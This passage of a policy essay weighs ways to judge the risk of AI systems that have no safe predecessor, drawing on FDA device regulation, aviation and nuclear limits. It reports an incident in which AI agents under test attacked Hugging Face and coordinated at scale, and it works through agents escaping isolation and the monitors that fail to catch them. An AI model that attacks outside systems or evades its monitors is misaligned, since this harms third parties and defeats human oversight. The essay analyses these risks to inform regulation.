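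The questions about limiting factors, frequency and defenses help rule out poor predecessors, but they don't always leave a good one. Conventional testing software is a poor predecessor for the agent because it can only run the checks that programmers gave it. Human testers can go beyond such checks, but they know that breaking into the wrong system could end their career. Last year's agents resemble the new one most closely, but their record may be short, and perhaps nobody ever accepted the risk they posed.

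### Systems built from harmless parts

A developer could avoid the dispute by comparing a system's abilities with older tools one at a time. A search engine finds public documents, a code editor helps people write programs, a scheduler runs jobs overnight and a messaging service lets people coordinate. These tools have been in use for years, and an agent that combines them might seem no more dangerous than its parts.

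Suppose an attack has five steps, and five older tools each perform one of them. None of the tools can complete the attack, so on its own each has a success rate of zero. An agent that performs every step with 90% reliability will succeed in:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%**

of attempts, if the steps are independent. Someone who compared each ability with its predecessor would find nothing wrong and would miss the entire risk. It is the same mistake as with a split predicate.

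*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes the related point that a capability may be below the level of concern until someone considers it together with another. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten abilities can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the number roughly doubles with each new ability. Most of these will be harmless, as they are in a smartphone, so a combination is a reason to test the whole system but not to assume it is harmful.

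The parts can also be copies of the same thing, as with the Hugging Face agents. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed what hundreds could do by sharing their results.

A skilled employee is a much better comparison for the combination than five separate tools, because an employee can also search, program, plan and coordinate with colleagues. The comparison may be a good guide to what a single agent can do but reveal little about how much harm many agents could cause, since an employee works on one thing at a time and an employer can't make 700 copies of the best one the same day.

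### Where the objection still succeeds

A predecessor may show how to prevent a harm even if it can't show how often the harm will occur. According to the NCSC's annual report, even hackers linked to governments often exploited flaws because organizations had not installed available patches quickly enough. Installing patches helps whether the attacker is a spy, a criminal or an AI agent. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own networks. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, was less optimistic about the near term, warning in September that attackers can adopt AI more freely than defenders can. Even if familiar defenses are the right ones, they may therefore come too late.

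Past events can also help to estimate H when N and p are unknown. Earlier blackouts are useful, for example, because a blackout leaves the same homes without power whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent caused it. This works only if the new harm is within the range of past harms. Earlier blackouts are a poor guide to what would happen if several countries lost power together, and no past event gives an upper limit for the harm from losing control of AI.

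The skeptic is also right that a new risk can be smaller than a familiar one. A new route with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 1,000 people would be expected to cause one-millionth of a death. If an old route that kills 1,000 people a year becomes 1% more common, it kills 10 more people a year. A company or government that concentrated on unprecedented risks could easily neglect larger, familiar ones.

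The first system to use a new capability also becomes a predecessor for later systems. Developers can now compare the next generation of agents with those that attacked Hugging Face in July, and some will probably be able to report an improvement. But nobody had agreed to accept the risk from the July agents, so improving on them would not make a new system acceptable.

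## Ways to judge risk without a predecessor

Under American law, a medical device with no predicate goes into Class III by default, so the manufacturer needs either premarket approval or, if the device's risks are lower, De Novo review.

### De Novo review

Congress created De Novo review in 1997 for devices that were in Class III only because they were new, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries (CBER)*. The manufacturer proposes a lower class and explains which special controls, if any, would limit the risks. It also submits laboratory results, clinical data where relevant, and an account of the device's probable benefits and risks. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency can grant the request only if the controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and its probable benefits outweigh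 its probable risks. In 2021, for example, the agency assigned Class II, with special controls, to a shoulder spacer that the body gradually absorbs (FDA, 2023).

Few devices take the De Novo route. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions, 69 De Novo requests and 90 applications for premarket approval or for major changes to approved devices, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. De Novo requests were about 1.6% of the total.

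Most De Novo requests also fail. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers 72 requests from fiscal year 2024 that the agency accepted for review. The agency granted 29 (40%) and declined 18. Manufacturers withdrew 13, and the agency deleted the other 12, as it does when a manufacturer doesn't answer its questions in time. Decisions took 248 days on average, about half of which was spent waiting for the manufacturer, compared with 139 days for 510(k) submissions from the same year. The low success rate doesn't prove that the review is strict, because the applications may have been weak, and a manufacturer can try again with more data.

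When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new type of device and publishes the special controls for that type. Other manufacturers can then use the device as a predicate and take what the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls the "less burdensome" 510(k) route, as Aidoc did when it cited Viz.AI's stroke software. De Novo review therefore gives a chain of comparisons a much better starting point, because the FDA has examined the first device and judged its risk acceptable. It doesn't stop later devices from drifting away from the first one. The special controls can stop some of that drift if they set a measurable standard, such as a minimum accuracy, but not if they only require a warning label.

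### Stated performance criteria

The FDA has another method for device types it understands well. Under its *Safety and Performance Based Pathway*, the agency identifies performance criteria, and a manufacturer can get 510(k) clearance by showing that its device meets them. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device center, gave the example of a spinal plate system. Its maker would test the plates against the criteria and would not need a side-by-side test with a predicate, according to 24x7 Magazine's *FDA Takes Steps to Modernize 510(k) Medical Device Program*. RAPS reported that the FDA had also drafted criteria for bone screws, soft contact lenses and MRI coils.

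Criteria like these can prevent predicate creep. If every device must keep its risk at or below a stated limit L, then after any number of generations:

**Rₙ ≤ L**

This bound doesn't depend on the number of generations, so a limit of 2.5% on an implant's complication rate would hold for the tenth version as well as the first. Tests would still miss some differences, but the errors would not build up because every manufacturer would start from the same criterion.

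The FDA's version is weaker than this because the criteria are optional. JD Supra reports that a manufacturer whose device doesn't meet them can still submit an ordinary 510(k), and that the criteria must relate to the performance of at least one device already on the market. If all the existing devices are mediocre, the criteria may be too. The method also depends on knowing which measurements predict harm. For example, testing a hip implant's strength would not have revealed that its metal surfaces shed particles. With a new AI capability, people often don't know what to measure.

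### Proposals for AI

Each proposal for judging AI repairs a different weakness in the argument from comparison.

| Proposal | Assumption it repairs | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | The predecessor's risk is acceptable | An estimate of the total risk |
| Safety case | The new system is no riskier in any way that matters | An argument that covers every serious way to cause harm |
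| Approval before release | The predecessor's risk is known and acceptable | Reliable tests and an independent regulator |
| Baseline fixed at a stated date | Each accepted system can be the baseline for the next | A record of the risk at that date |
| Running total across developers | Small additions to risk stay small together | Comparable estimates for every developer |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | The predecessor's risk is known | Data on harm, and the power to act on it |

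### Absolute limits

An absolute limit sets how much risk is too much, regardless of how risky any predecessor was. Aviation has a single limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and it also considers a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. For risks between two such thresholds, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find that rule vague and say it can discourage innovation.

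The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. Suppose a government allowed AI agents one serious failure per billion hours of operation. A million agents running around the clock would work 8.76 billion hours a year, so the limit would allow almost nine serious failures in that time. The period covered matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a limit on harm within 12 months could leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

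Someone also has to choose the limit, and regulators have chosen very different ones. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which they called "the competing form of generating electricity". An absolute limit can therefore be based on a comparison with a predecessor. But a regulator makes that comparison once and in public, so the limit doesn't change each time a company builds something new.

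The harder problem is showing that a system meets the limit. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one per billion hours. Aircraft engineers can avoid such long tests by multiplying the failure rates of independent systems. If three independent systems each fail in 1 of every 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. AI developers can't multiply the failure rates of three copies of a model, because a flaw in one copy is in all of them.

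For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using absolute limits mainly to set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that trigger extra safeguards. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could contribute to harm and estimate how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. After that, it would mostly test for the ability, which is much easier to measure than the risk. This is a sensible compromise, but the threshold still depends on an uncertain estimate of risk.

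A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the result. This helps only if the assessors don't share a bias. If five of them each underestimate by 20%, the combined estimate will be about two-thirds too low, because the estimates for each stage are multiplied together.

### Safety cases

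A developer writing a safety case starts with an overall claim, such as that a system is safe enough for a particular use, then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, the claim that AI agents will not attack outside systems during a test might depend on the claims that the agents are isolated and that monitoring will stop any that escape.

Suppose the isolation fails in 1% of tests and the monitoring misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes undetected in 0.05% of tests. But the agents good enough to escape may also be the best at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses all of them, the figure is 1%, 20 times as high. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer see how much the estimate depends on independence and ask for evidence of it.

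If OpenAI had written a safety case for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a reviewer might have asked someone to try to break the agents' isolation before the test. The reviewer might also have accepted the claim that the agents were isolated, and the safety case would then only have recorded the mistake.

Safety cases take a lot of skilled work, because a developer needs a new argument for each system and each major change, and reviewers need enough access to check it. They are also open to bias, because the developer who writes the argument usually wants to release the system, and it is easier to collect support for a claim than to look for ways it could be wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that regulators could use safety cases to check companies' estimates but may still have to make their own.

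A safety case can also rely on comparison. Lee and colleagues wrote one for an AI system that reviews government tenders, and its central claim was that the system did no worse than a human. The advantage of a safety case is that it can include dangers the predecessor never had, if someone thinks of them.

### Approval before release

Developers could also have to get a regulator's permission first. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for frontier AI modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would work as follows:

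1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing applies for permission, describing the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for releasing it and for keeping it safe afterward.

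Supporters of this approach point out that there are few frontier models to review, because training one is so expensive, and that developers build them in similar stages. Approval would also give the regulator information that companies otherwise keep to themselves.

*Certified Safe* draws a parallel with drugs before 1938. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

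The parallel is persuasive about incentives but less so about testing. The first laboratory to check the drug for toxicity found the poison, so a law that made companies run such tests could prevent a similar disaster. No equivalent test reliably shows whether a frontier model is dangerous. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main challenges for its proposal.

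Another objection is that regulators approve a drug for particular uses, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions and tools. They also report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A regulator could respond by concentrating on single events that would cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company stands between the developer and the victim. Approval would be more practical because the regulator wouldn't have to examine every use, but other laws would have to address smaller harms.

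People who recommend "the FDA model" may also mean different things. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) suggests that a process like 510(k) could be instructive for limited-risk AI systems, but warns that it could slow or discourage development. AI regulators who copied the 510(k) test as well as the paperwork would also copy its dependence on predicates. *Certified Safe* presents the FDA's record on drugs and devices as a success for approval, although most devices the agency reviews only have to match an earlier one. Premarket approval is a closer model for the proposal, but it does not guarantee safety. More than a third of the approved devices that Mooghali and colleagues studied later had a serious recall.

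Approval also has to come early enough. A rule that applied only to sales would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during a test. Requiring permission before training would help, but a developer could still use a model internally without authorization. The amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, so a threshold based on it could miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. Delay is the most obvious drawback. If reviews took about eight months on average, as De Novo reviews do, newer models might overtake the one under review before anybody could use it.

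### A fixed baseline and a running total

A regulator can keep comparison but prevent drift by fixing the baseline at a stated date. Anthropic already does this for one of its thresholds. In the earlier example, suppose that an amateur hacker had a 2% chance of breaking into a company's network in 2023, and that a government allows an increase of at most 3 percentage points above that level. Once a model brings the chance to 5%, the next developer can't justify adding another point by saying that its model is only slightly better than the last one.

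Fixing the baseline at the level of risk in 2023 also removes an excuse for recklessness, because what competitors do later can't change that level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

A 2023 baseline becomes harder to use each year. Researchers need old test results, old models and people willing to work without newer models. Defenses also change. If companies have improved their security since 2023, the tools of that year would succeed less often today, so the analyst has to decide whether to assume 2023 defenses or current ones. More fundamentally, a risk isn't acceptable just because it existed by a certain date, as the metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 show.

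A fixed baseline also leaves open which developer may use the remaining allowance. If each company has its own, the total can still grow with the number of companies. A government could instead keep a running total. Suppose it allows a 1% chance per year of some catastrophe, and each of three companies has an independent 0.4% chance of causing it. The total is:

**1 − (0.996 × 0.996 × 0.996) = 1.2%**

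Each company's risk is well below 1%, but their combined risk exceeds the limit, so at least one has to reduce its risk. The government would have to choose which. If it divided the limit equally, each company's share would shrink whenever a new company entered the market. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies for hurrying.

Governments have limited some kinds of pollution this way, but they can measure what comes out of a chimney, whereas they would have to estimate AI risk. The facts needed for an estimate are split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. Companies and governments would have to combine this information and estimate the risk from all the models together, because adding up each company's marginal risk can leave out most of the total. The total would include foreign models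 and copies of open-weight models, which the government might be unable to control, so a domestic company could lose its whole allowance because of models built elsewhere.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Some risks become clear only when people use a system, so several proposals rely on evidence gathered after release. The Institute of Medicine wanted to combine monitoring with review before sale. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) applies a similar idea to AI that changes through updates. It warns that even expected changes can add up until the software performs in ways nobody anticipated. It also traces the chain of predicates behind Arterys Oncology DL, which helps diagnose liver and lung cancer. The FDA cleared it in 2018, and the chain runs back through heart-imaging software from 1998 to devices from before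 1976.

The chapter suggests regular audits, using measures of success that the regulator chose at approval. Alternatively, the authorization could expire automatically, for example after five years. At present a device stays on the market unless the manufacturer or the government removes it, and the FDA has forced a recall only four times. With an expiry date, the manufacturer would have to show that the device still merited authorization. The drawback is repeated reviews, including many for products that have caused no trouble.

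Monitoring needs good data. The FDA is setting up a program to actively monitor device safety across 20 million people, according to its *CDRH Annual Report* (2025). If 1% of them use a device that seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users, the program would cover 200,000 users and about two cases, which would be easy to miss. NTIA considers the FDA's adverse event database a useful model for AI, but warns of too many reports if "incident" isn't clearly defined.

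A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded. A regulator that relied on its power to withdraw systems would therefore have to treat the release of weights as a separate, irreversible decision.

Monitoring also identifies risks from harm that has already happened. This may be reasonable for software that occasionally misjudges a scan, but it is a poor way to discover that a model can cause a catastrophe. Near misses can give earlier warning. The attack on Hugging Face caused no disaster, but it showed that agents could organize themselves on a large scale. However, a large incident may happen without a smaller one first.

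### The missing estimate

All these methods work better with a good estimate of absolute risk, which is hardest to get for rare and new harms. By the earlier rule of thumb, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million a year would take 3 million years without one, and AI systems change every few months. Experts therefore have to rely on models and judgment, but they have few past incidents to check these against and don't understand well why AI systems fail. People turned to comparison partly to avoid having to estimate absolute risk, but they can't avoid it when a harm has no predecessor.

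Suppose a government sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for some catastrophe, and experts put the risk from a new model anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Those estimates fall on both sides of the limit, so the outcome depends on what happens when nobody knows whether the model meets it. Device law keeps a new kind of device off the market until its maker produces enough evidence, while the voluntary safety frameworks let an AI company decide for itself whether to go ahead.

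A government could adopt the device rule for AI without a better estimate of the risk, but the rule would sometimes keep out safe and useful systems. The case for adopting it anyway is strongest when a wrong approval can't be reversed. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can approve it later, although people lose its benefits in the meantime, but it can't take back weights that it wrongly allowed a company to publish.
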